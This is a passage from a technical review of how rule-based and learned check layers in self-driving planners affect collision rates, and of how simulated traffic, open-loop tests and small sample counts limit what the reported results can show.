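The network alone drove poorly, with a collision every 11 miles. The collision count also includes coming within 5 cm of the road boundary. The network tended to cut corners, so leaving the drivable surface was one of the main reasons the layer rejected a trajectory. A map is enough to catch that mistake. Vitelli and colleagues do not report collisions with other vehicles separately, so it is unclear how much the layer reduced these crashes, which matter most at a junction.

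Some of the remaining failures came from wrong predictions of other drivers. In one example, the network's last acceptable trajectory had brought the car close to the dividing line when an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed, and the fallback could no longer keep a comfortable distance. Wider safety margins would help in such cases but would make the car drive more passively.

The system also drove more than 150 miles in downtown San Francisco with safety drivers supervising, and the fallback layer was in control about 7.9 percent of the time. At the collision rate simulated with the layer, 150 miles would produce 0.7 collisions on average, so the road test was too short to confirm that rate.

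### Ranking many proposals by rules

PLUTO, a planner from 2024, proposes many trajectories and uses rules to choose among them. For each lane the car could follow, its network outputs 12 eight-second trajectories, with a confidence for each. The program keeps the 20 with the highest confidence and simulates how the car would follow them, since a real car does not track its plan exactly. It excludes those that lead to an at-fault collision with another road user, based on that road user's predicted path. Rules then score the rest for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules, and the final score adds 0.3 times the network's confidence. The car follows the highest-scoring trajectory unchanged, so this step can't help if all the proposals are bad.

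The nuPlan benchmark tests planners in 15-second closed-loop simulations based on recorded traffic. The table gives scores out of 100 for 1,090 scenarios in which the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The PLUTO paper also tests PlanTF, an earlier imitation planner, with the same post-processing.

| Planner | No at-fault collisions | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF alone | 94.1 | 89.8 | 93.7 |
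| PlanTF with post-processing | 97.1 | 92.9 | 91.1 |
| PLUTO alone | 96.2 | 89.6 | 96.4 |
| PLUTO with post-processing | 98.3 | 93.7 | 91.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules only) | 98.1 | 92.1 | 95.5 |

For both networks, post-processing removed at least half of the points lost to collisions and also increased progress. SafetyNet's layer can only reject a trajectory, but PLUTO's rules also reward progress, so they can replace a slow proposal with a faster one. Only comfort got worse, which the developers attribute to more emergency stops. In traffic that reacts to the car, PLUTO's overall score rose from 80.0 to 92.1, but there are no separate figures for collisions and progress.

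The rules score trajectories on nearly the same criteria as the benchmark, which gives them an advantage in this test. PDM-Closed has no learned planner, but it scores close to PLUTO by applying similar rules to variations of a simple car-following formula. Much of the final score may therefore come from the ranking rather than the network. For this reason, *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance* (2025) lists planners with added refinement as a separate "hybrid" group, and *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) leaves out planners whose scores rely heavily on rule-based post-processing.

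A smaller test on at most 280 other scenarios varied how PLUTO chooses its trajectory:

| Choice by | No at-fault collisions | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's confidence | 97.6 | 91.3 | 96.4 |
| Rules | 96.8 | 98.4 | 80.3 |
| Rules and confidence | 98.4 | 93.3 | 93.2 |
| The same, assuming constant speeds | 97.8 | 93.2 | 90.8 |

Choosing trajectories by rules alone led to faster, rougher driving and a worse collision score than ignoring the rules. Most of the improvement in the collision score disappeared when the program assumed that other road users would keep their speed instead of using the network's predictions. But a difference of 0.8 points is only about two scenarios, so the collision figures are weak evidence.

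### Learning to score trajectories

A learned score avoids the need to write rules for every situation. *End-to-End Driving with Online Trajectory Evaluation via BEV World Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WoTE, a planner that adjusts 256 typical human trajectories to the current scene. For each one, a world model predicts a compressed top-down map of the scene two and four seconds ahead. Another network uses these predictions to estimate how similar the trajectory is to human driving and how a simulator would rate it for collisions, progress and other criteria. The car follows the trajectory with the best combined score.

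They tested it on NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 12,000 recorded scenarios in which the traffic does not react to the car. The no-collision and progress scores are again out of 100.

| Method | No collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| One trajectory, no scoring | 96.4 | 76.2 |
| Scoring from the current scene | 97.1 | 78.2 |
| Scoring with the predicted future | 98.0 | 79.9 |

Both scores improved at each step, and predicting the future accounted for more than half of the improvement in the collision score. But the version without scoring is an earlier planner, TransFuser, which outputs a single trajectory, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring the same proposals.

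Li and colleagues also switched off parts of the score in the trained system. The no-collision score was 97.9 when the system chose trajectories only by similarity to human driving, and 96.5 when it used only the predicted simulator ratings. The difference corresponds to about 170 scenarios, so it is much stronger evidence than the similar result for PLUTO. Progress was higher with the simulator ratings (79.2 against 77.7), so one explanation for the lower no-collision score is that these ratings favor faster trajectories. Another is the optimizer's curse, since similarity to human driving keeps the car from choosing unusual trajectories that the network overrates. With both parts, the no-collision score was 98.0 and progress was 79.9.

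The effect was small in closed-loop simulation. Adding the scoring to an existing planner raised the share of successful routes on Bench2Drive, a 220-route benchmark in CARLA, from 30.0 to 31.4 percent, or three more routes. The results do not include separate collision figures.

A newer planner, RFWorld, computes one shared representation of the scene and reads from it along each trajectory instead of predicting a separate future for every candidate. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026) report in *Trajectory Evaluation via Rollout-Free World Model for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that it achieved a no-collision score of 99.0 and a progress score of 84.6 on NAVSIM, compared with 98.5 and 81.9 for WoTE. RFWorld scores 1,024 candidates in 37.5 milliseconds. On Bench2Drive, however, it completed the same number of routes as WoTE.

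The world model only helped when training required it to predict the future scene:

| World model | Trained to predict the future | No collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 98.7 | 83.4 |
| yes | no | 98.5 | 82.3 |
| no | yes | 98.8 | 83.7 |
| yes | yes | 99.0 | 84.6 |

A learned score can have the same errors as the network that proposes the trajectories. In RFWorld, both use the same processed camera and lidar data. If this processing misses a pedestrian, the network may propose a trajectory through the pedestrian's position, and the score will not penalize it. Generating more candidates does not help, because they are all scored using the same faulty data. Wang and colleagues report that RFWorld fails mainly when these scene features are inaccurate or when something relevant is near or beyond the edge of the observed area. The errors then carry over into the scores and can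 lead to collisions. A hand-written check has the same weakness if it gets its list of road users from the same sensors and software.

### A hand-written and a learned cost map

*PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows a direct comparison of the two kinds of score. PLAN-S adds a *cost map*, a grid of the surroundings that marks moving obstacles, fixed obstacles, areas off the road and lanes the car should prefer. With WoTE, it adds up the cost along each of the 256 trajectories and lowers the scores of those with higher totals, leaving WoTE itself unchanged. The map can follow a hand-designed formula or come from a trained network.

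| Cost map added to WoTE | No collision | Progress | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5 | 81.9 | 94.9 |
| Hand-written | 98.5 | 81.7 | 97.7 |
| Learned | 98.3 | 81.6 | 97.5 |

The last column measures whether the car keeps enough time to react before a possible collision. Both maps improved this score considerably but did not reduce collisions. Adding the hand-written and learned costs gave a slightly lower overall score than using either alone, so combining them does not simply cancel their errors.

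Qiu and colleagues argue that the learned map is better in hard scenes, which are the 990 where WoTE's overall score was below 70. In those scenes, the overall score averaged 24.2 for WoTE, 39.3 with the hand-written map and 56.5 with the learned map. In the 8,196 easy scenes, where WoTE scored at least 90, the average was 2 points lower with the learned map than with the hand-written one.

This split is weak evidence that the learned map handles difficult traffic better. Because WoTE's own failures define the hard scenes, any change that often makes the car choose a different trajectory will tend to help in those scenes and hurt in the easy ones. The separate figures for the hard scenes give no-collision scores of 72.1 with the hand-written map and 78.9 with the learned one, and progress scores of 13.0 and 40.3. These figures also conflict with the overall results, because a score of 72.1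 in the 990 hard scenes would mean more points lost to collisions than the hand-written map lost in the entire test.

The other test of PLAN-S used nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, with ResWorld as the planner. ResWorld outputs one trajectory, and the cost map influences that trajectory while ResWorld is still refining it.

| Version | Collisions | Average distance from the human trajectory |
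|---|---|---|
| Without cost map | 0.157% | 0.551 m |
| With cost map | 0.137% | 0.549 m |
| Map also adjusted to the car's motion and driving style | 0.111% | 0.545 m |

The full version has 29 percent fewer collisions, but collisions are so rare that the difference is about three trajectories in 6,000. The cost map without the adjustment accounts for about one of those three. This test has no progress score, and distance from the human trajectory is a poor substitute because a car can deviate by driving either faster or slower.

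### Replacing a trajectory only when risk rises

*RiskWorld* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of a check that makes the car too cautious by intervening too readily. The system chooses among 12 trajectories, each three seconds long. Ten are typical human trajectories for the car's speed and navigation command, and two are slower alternatives. The system first picks one using only the current scene. It then predicts once, for all 12, which areas other road users will occupy, and compares this prediction with a scene in which nothing moves. A trajectory's collision score rises if the predicted movement makes it more dangerous.

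The car keeps its first choice unless that trajectory's risk rises by a set margin or crosses a threshold. A replacement must not be riskier than the first choice over any period the system compares, and must be clearly less risky over at least one. It also must not be much farther than the first choice from the trajectory the network predicts a human would take. The correction can only increase the estimated risk, so it never lowers a trajectory's risk because another vehicle is about to clear the way.

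On 5,119 recorded situations from nuScenes, the second step reduced the average collision rate from 0.12 to 0.09 percent. Over the full three seconds, the rate fell from 0.17 to 0.14 percent. This rate counts each half-second position separately, so the difference is about nine positions out of 30,700, several of which may belong to the same trajectory. The average distance from the human trajectory stayed at 0.40 m. Zeng and colleagues do not report progress. When they set all predicted movement to zero, the average collision rate returned to 0.12 percent, which suggests the benefit depends on predicting how traffic moves.

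A perturbation test measured how much the choice of trajectory depends on the system's risk features, which describe the road and the position and motion of other road users. The candidate trajectories, camera features and network weights stayed the same.

| Risk features | Collisions | Average distance from the human trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.09% | 0.40 m |
| Set to zero | 0.28% | 0.63 m |
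| Taken from another situation | 0.27% | 0.49 m |

The test shows that the system uses these features and that they have to match the current scene. Adding the risk assessment step lowers the collision rate only from 0.12 to 0.09 percent. The test does not show that the step cuts collisions to a third, because the same features also help the system make its first choice, and it never learned to drive without them. The test does show that if the risk features were wrong on the road, the car could choose worse trajectories from the same 12.

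That danger does not appear in the main results, because the system received the annotated positions of all road users instead of detecting them itself. As in the test of CorrRisk-WM, the car never drove the chosen trajectory. Such open-loop results are weaker evidence about crashes than the closed-loop tests of SafetyNet and PLUTO.

### Checks in vehicles on the road

Some developers describe similar designs. In *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025), Waymo mentions a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies a generative model's trajectories in its driverless taxis. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, warned in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. In *AI Alignment*, Aurora describes a "Proposer-Ranker architecture" for its self-driving system and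 treats clear traffic rules as requirements that every driver must meet. In the open-source driving software Autoware, several learned planners can propose trajectories in parallel. According to Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface*, the ranker falls back on a simple rule-based planner that follows the center of the lane.

Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports that over more than 170 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 percent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, depending on crash severity. These figures are for the whole system. Waymo does not appear to have published a comparison with and without the validation layer, so the layer's separate effect on crashes is unknown.

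## What driving simulations can and cannot show about collision rates

Without such a comparison from real roads, nearly all the evidence about the second step alone comes from simulators and recorded drives. The collision rate in these tests depends on the car, but also on how the other drivers behave, how many runs the researchers made and how they counted a car that never set off.

### How the other cars behave

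Simulated traffic can ignore the car under test, replay recorded movements or react to the car. Hoel and colleagues chose traffic that ignores the truck, and the aggressive drivers in the 2019 study also fail to brake for the turning car. This raises collision rates and understates how much driving time caution adds per avoided collision. With a threshold of 3.0, the variance rule prevented 12 collisions per 1,000 crossings and added 1.7 seconds to each crossing, or 2.4 minutes per avoided collision. If nine out of ten drivers would have braked in time, the rule would have prevented only about one collision per 1,000 crossings. The delay per crossing would stay the same, because the truck stops whether or not the other driver would have braked, so the added driving time would rise to 24 minutes per avoided collision.

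Replayed traffic also doesn't brake for a car that pulls out, and it can hit the tested car from behind when that car brakes. Suppose the tested car is driving at 10 m/s, 15 m ahead of another car at the same speed, and brakes at 4 m/s². A driver behind it who reacts after one second and brakes equally hard stops 5 m away. A replayed car continues at 10 m/s and hits the tested car 2.75 seconds after it starts braking.

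Traffic in MetaDrive replays recordings and does not react to the planner's car, so slowing down can cause a rear-end collision. For this reason, Qu and colleagues, who had trained their risk network not to rate harder braking as riskier, dropped that rule while the planner practiced in MetaDrive. A risk-assessment step that works mostly by braking will therefore tend to look worse in replayed traffic than it should. The nuPlan benchmark reduces this problem by penalizing only at-fault collisions.

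In most simulations with reactive traffic, including nuPlan's, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues (2025) explain in *When Planners Meet Reality* that these cars ignore vehicles in neighboring lanes, even one that is trying to merge, and brake too hard if it merges anyway. A planner can score well by exploiting this passivity. Pedestrians and cyclists do not react at all. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes nuPlan, says their behavior is often uncooperative and hard to model.

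*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the rule-based cars near the tested car with cars controlled by a neural network. The table gives overall scores out of 100 in a set of hard scenarios. Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF are learned planners without rule-based post-processing.

| Driver of the tested car | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 68.8 | 85.9 |
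| PDM-Closed (rules only) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 |

PDM-Closed had the highest score of the three planners in rule-based traffic and the lowest in learned traffic. The recorded human driving scored 17 points higher in learned traffic than in rule-based traffic, though the driving was the same in both. Because a replay cannot respond to the simulated traffic, the gain suggests that the learned traffic stays closer to what happened on the road.

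The traffic model also changed the collision rate. With the same planner, the rate of collisions involving the tested car was 2.33 percent in rule-based traffic, 1.45 percent in learned traffic and 1.53 percent in replayed traffic. Switching from rule-based to learned traffic thus reduced the collision rate by 38 percent, about as much as some second steps do.

Learned traffic does not settle which scores are right, because the scores shift differently under different traffic models. Nearly all of the 14 planners that Hagedorn and colleagues tested with another learned traffic model scored lower, while four of the five learned planners in the study by Peng and colleagues scored higher. Both groups found that rule-based planners lose points in hard scenarios. But in the most difficult lane changes, Hagedorn and colleagues saw learned planners fail abruptly while rule-based ones maintained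 reasonable basic driving, which is an argument for a hand-written fallback.

It is safest to test with several kinds of traffic, as *Driving is a Game* (2025) does with replayed, rule-based and learned vehicles. In *CaRL* (2025), just switching from replayed to rule-based traffic lowered Diffusion-Planner's score from 90 to 83.

### Why recordings cannot show what braking would have changed

In an open-loop test, the program receives a recorded moment and outputs a trajectory. The test compares this trajectory with the human driver's, or with the recorded positions of other road users. The car never drives the trajectory, and the next moment comes from the recording whatever the program outputs. The results for CorrRisk-WM and RiskWorld, and the NAVSIM results for WoTE, come from open-loop tests.

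Measuring the effect of a braking decision requires comparing what happens with and without braking. A recording contains only what happened after the human's choice. If the human drove through a junction and the second step would have stopped at the line, the recording cannot show whether the driver behind would have stopped too, or how long the car would have waited for another gap. An open-loop test also returns the car to the recorded state at every moment, so it has no timeouts and cannot detect a car that would brake at the line forever.

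*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives more reasons why the two kinds of test disagree. Open-loop tests put the program only in situations that a human expert got into, so they don't show how it deals with the results of its own mistakes, as it must when it drives. They also often penalize a good maneuver because the human chose a different one.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite order. *Common Misconceptions in Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared PDM-Closed with PDM-Open, a network that predicts the human's trajectory from the center line of the route and ignores other traffic. PDM-Open scored 86 in the open-loop test and 54 in closed-loop simulation, while PDM-Closed scored 44 and 92. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise found almost no correlation between closed-loop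 scores and the average distance from the human trajectory. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covered several simulated towns and found even worse correlations than earlier work had. Giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain improved the correlation by 13 percent in CARLA.

NAVSIM does better because it scores collisions and progress instead of similarity to the human driver. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the overall scores was 0.90, where 1 means both benchmarks rank the planners in the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for NAVSIM's progress score but only 0.45 for its no-collision score. With eight planners, a correlation of at least 0.45 in either direction would arise by chance about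 one time in four.

The result may be weak partly because good planners' no-collision scores are close together, mostly between 96 and 99. The comparison also found that planners that gained safety by making less progress ranked high on NAVSIM but did worse in closed loop, where they lost points for timeouts and slow driving. An open-loop test is therefore least reliable for judging the kind of change that a cautious second step makes. The survey recommends testing with both recorded data and reactive closed-loop simulation before making a strong claim.

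### How much the counts can prove

In mixed traffic, the 2019 comparison had about 672 collisions without CVaR and 280 with it, in 40,000 runs each. If the only source of chance is the selection of test runs, the 95 percent confidence intervals for the collision rate are 1.55 to 1.81 percent without CVaR and 0.62 to 0.78 percent with it. The gap between these intervals is too large for luck in the test runs to explain the difference.

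A count of zero needs more care. With CVaR, the car had no collisions in 10,000 platoon runs. If the true probability of a collision is $p$, the probability of no collision in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives } p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the car completes 10,000 simulated crossings without a collision, its collision rate in the simulation could still be as high as 0.03 percent, or one collision in about 3,300 crossings, at 95 percent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the car would have to complete three million crossings without a collision.

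The numbers in the 2021 study are much smaller. A rate of 0.2 percent in 1,000 episodes means two collisions per trained network, or ten for all five networks. With ten observed collisions, the expected number could plausibly be anywhere from five to 18, which puts the true rate between 0.1 and nearly 0.4 percent. The rate of 0.0 percent at the strictest threshold could include one or two collisions in 5,000 episodes, because the paper rounds to one decimal place. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, researchers would need about 23,500 episodes per method, though fewer may be enough if both methods drive the same episodes.

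These calculations do not account for random variation in training. Bernhard and colleagues tested the version of each network that had performed best during its training, which hides how much the results vary. For example, if ten versions have collision rates with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, the best one's rate will typically be about 0.5 points below the average. Choosing the best version should not favor CVaR, because the same network drives with and without it. But a network from another training run would make different errors, and CVaR might correct more or fewer of them.

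Hoel and colleagues trained one of their methods, an ensemble of three networks without return distributions, five times. Its collision rate averaged 3.0 percent, with a standard deviation between trainings of 1.0 percentage points, which is as large as the entire effect of CVaR in the 2019 study.

Results from several random seeds do not always include variation between training runs. In CARLA, Qu and colleagues used the same trained networks for all three seeds, which changed the traffic and the planner's random candidates. In MetaDrive, they trained three separate systems.

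### Measures that reward standing still

In the 2019 study, the Wang measure had a low average collision rate partly because the car never entered the junction in the platoon scenario. Its average crossing time also looks short because it excludes those timeouts. The average was 4.68 seconds over the other three scenarios, compared with 5.16 seconds for the policy alone over all four. Counting each timeout as 14 seconds raises the Wang measure's average to 7.01 seconds.

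Hoel and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a timeout as 100 seconds. But their average crossing time also includes episodes that end in a collision, so early crashes lower it. The DQN collided in 4.0 percent of episodes. If those crashes happened after 15 seconds on average, they lowered its reported average by about 0.7 seconds.

Composite scores combine safety and progress, and the designers of each score choose how much each counts. Under CARLA's driving score, a car that stops permanently halfway along the route gets 0.5, the same as a car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian. A car that completes the route but runs two red lights gets 0.49.

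In nuPlan, an at-fault collision reduces the score for that scenario to zero. Otherwise the score is a weighted average of progress, comfort and other criteria. Peng and colleagues add two simpler figures: the share of scenarios with a score above zero, and the share in which the car scores above one half on every core criterion. In hard scenarios with learned traffic, PDM-Closed scored above zero in 81 percent and PlanTF in 79 percent. But PDM-Closed scored above one half on every core criterion in only 47 percent, compared with 67 percent for PlanTF.

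A test of a second step should report the share of runs that end in each outcome, including success, collision and timeout, so that the shares add up to 100 percent. It should also give a crossing time that includes timeouts and state how that time accounts for collisions. *Balancing Progress and Safety* reports all the outcomes. In the lightest traffic, adding a risk term to the reward cut collisions from 35.5 to 19.6 percent of episodes, but the share in which the car left the road rose from 0.2 to 7.3 percent. Total failures therefore fell by 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for collisions alone.

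### Comparisons that would isolate the second step

If collisions fall after researchers add a second step, four comparisons can show how much of the improvement comes from the step itself. For three of the closed-loop studies, the table shows which of these comparisons each study includes.

| Comparison | Bernhard and colleagues | Hoel and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network weights with and without the step | yes | yes | yes |
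| Policy retrained with a larger collision penalty | no | no | no |
| Risk-averse policy with the same crossing time | no | approximately | no |
| Conditions unlike those in training | no | faster cars, for the ensemble | two new towns |

Using the same weights with and without risk assessment rules out better training as the cause of a difference in collision rates. The tests of SafetyNet and PLUTO also rule this out, as does Yu and colleagues' test of a fixed filter on a trained network.

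Retraining with a larger collision penalty would show whether the second step only makes up for a badly chosen reward. *Balancing Progress and Safety* describes a case where a trained car drives into a stationary obstacle blocking the road, because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for a crash. A second step that stopped this car would prevent a collision, but so might a better reward function. This especially matters for the 2019 study, where the penalty for a collision was only as large as the penalty for 40 seconds of delay. *Balancing Progress and Safety* compares different rewards, but its cars have no second step.

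Comparing methods at the same crossing time shows whether the risk assessment step does more than make the car wait. The results of Hoel and colleagues allow a rough comparison of this kind between the variance rule and training with CVaR. At crossing times of 34 to 35 seconds and at around 40 seconds, the rule had half the collision rate of CVaR training. These differences are about three and two times their standard errors, respectively, over the five training runs, so the advantage is probably real, at least in this one kind of traffic.

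Testing in unfamiliar conditions can show whether the risk estimate fails when the policy does. The ensemble of Hoel and colleagues passed such a test with faster cars, but more runs timed out.

### From simulated collisions to real roads

Collision rates from simulations like these are stress-test results and cannot serve as estimates for a real road. With CVaR, the car at the T-junction crashed once in 143 crossings. At that rate, a person who made ten such turns a day would crash about every two weeks. The final version of SAFER hit 5.5 pedestrians per 100 km, which would be 550 pedestrians in a year of 10,000 km. The T-junction test consists only of turns through tight gaps and leaves out ordinary driving.

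Some tests create danger deliberately. In *ScenePilot*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) train the surrounding vehicles to make the tested car crash. They point out that such training can produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. For example, if two cars approach head-on, each travelling at 10 m/s and able to brake at 8 m/s², braking alone cannot prevent a crash when they are less than 12.5 m apart. They also calculate whether swerving would help, and look for situations that a car could still escape but the tested system does not. Their scenarios raised collision rates by 6.2 percentage points while keeping impossible situations rare. In a test set with many unavoidable crashes, even an excellent second step would seem to achieve little.

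A percentage reduction in collisions may carry over to the road better than an absolute rate, but the size of the reduction depends on how common each situation is. In the 2019 study, the reduction with CVaR ranged from 43 percent in the right turn with two cars to 100 percent in front of the platoon, so the overall reduction of 58 percent applies only if all four situations are equally common.

There is limited direct evidence on whether simulation results carry over to the road. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared simulated and real drives using events from road tests of a self-driving system, including intersections and stops. For each event, the simulator replayed two seconds of the recording and then continued in closed loop for eight seconds. Measures such as the car's deviation from its lane center and its distance to the nearest road user correlated strongly with their values in the real drive.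 With such a correlation, engineers can combine a few road tests with many simulated ones to estimate performance on the road more precisely. To do this for collisions, they would first need enough real crashes to measure the correlation.

Simulation may rank systems correctly even when its absolute rates are wrong. *DREAM* (2026) compared three policies for robot arms on two tasks, in reality and in a simulated reconstruction. The policies ranked in the same order in both settings, although success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points lower in simulation. The order would match by chance one time in six on one task, and one time in 36 on both. The result also may not carry over to driving, because a robot arm packing fruit does not have to predict what other drivers will do.

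Researchers could make a similar check on a two-step design without waiting for crashes. They could run the same policy with and without its second step, in simulation and on a test track, and compare more frequent events such as hard braking, near misses and long waits.
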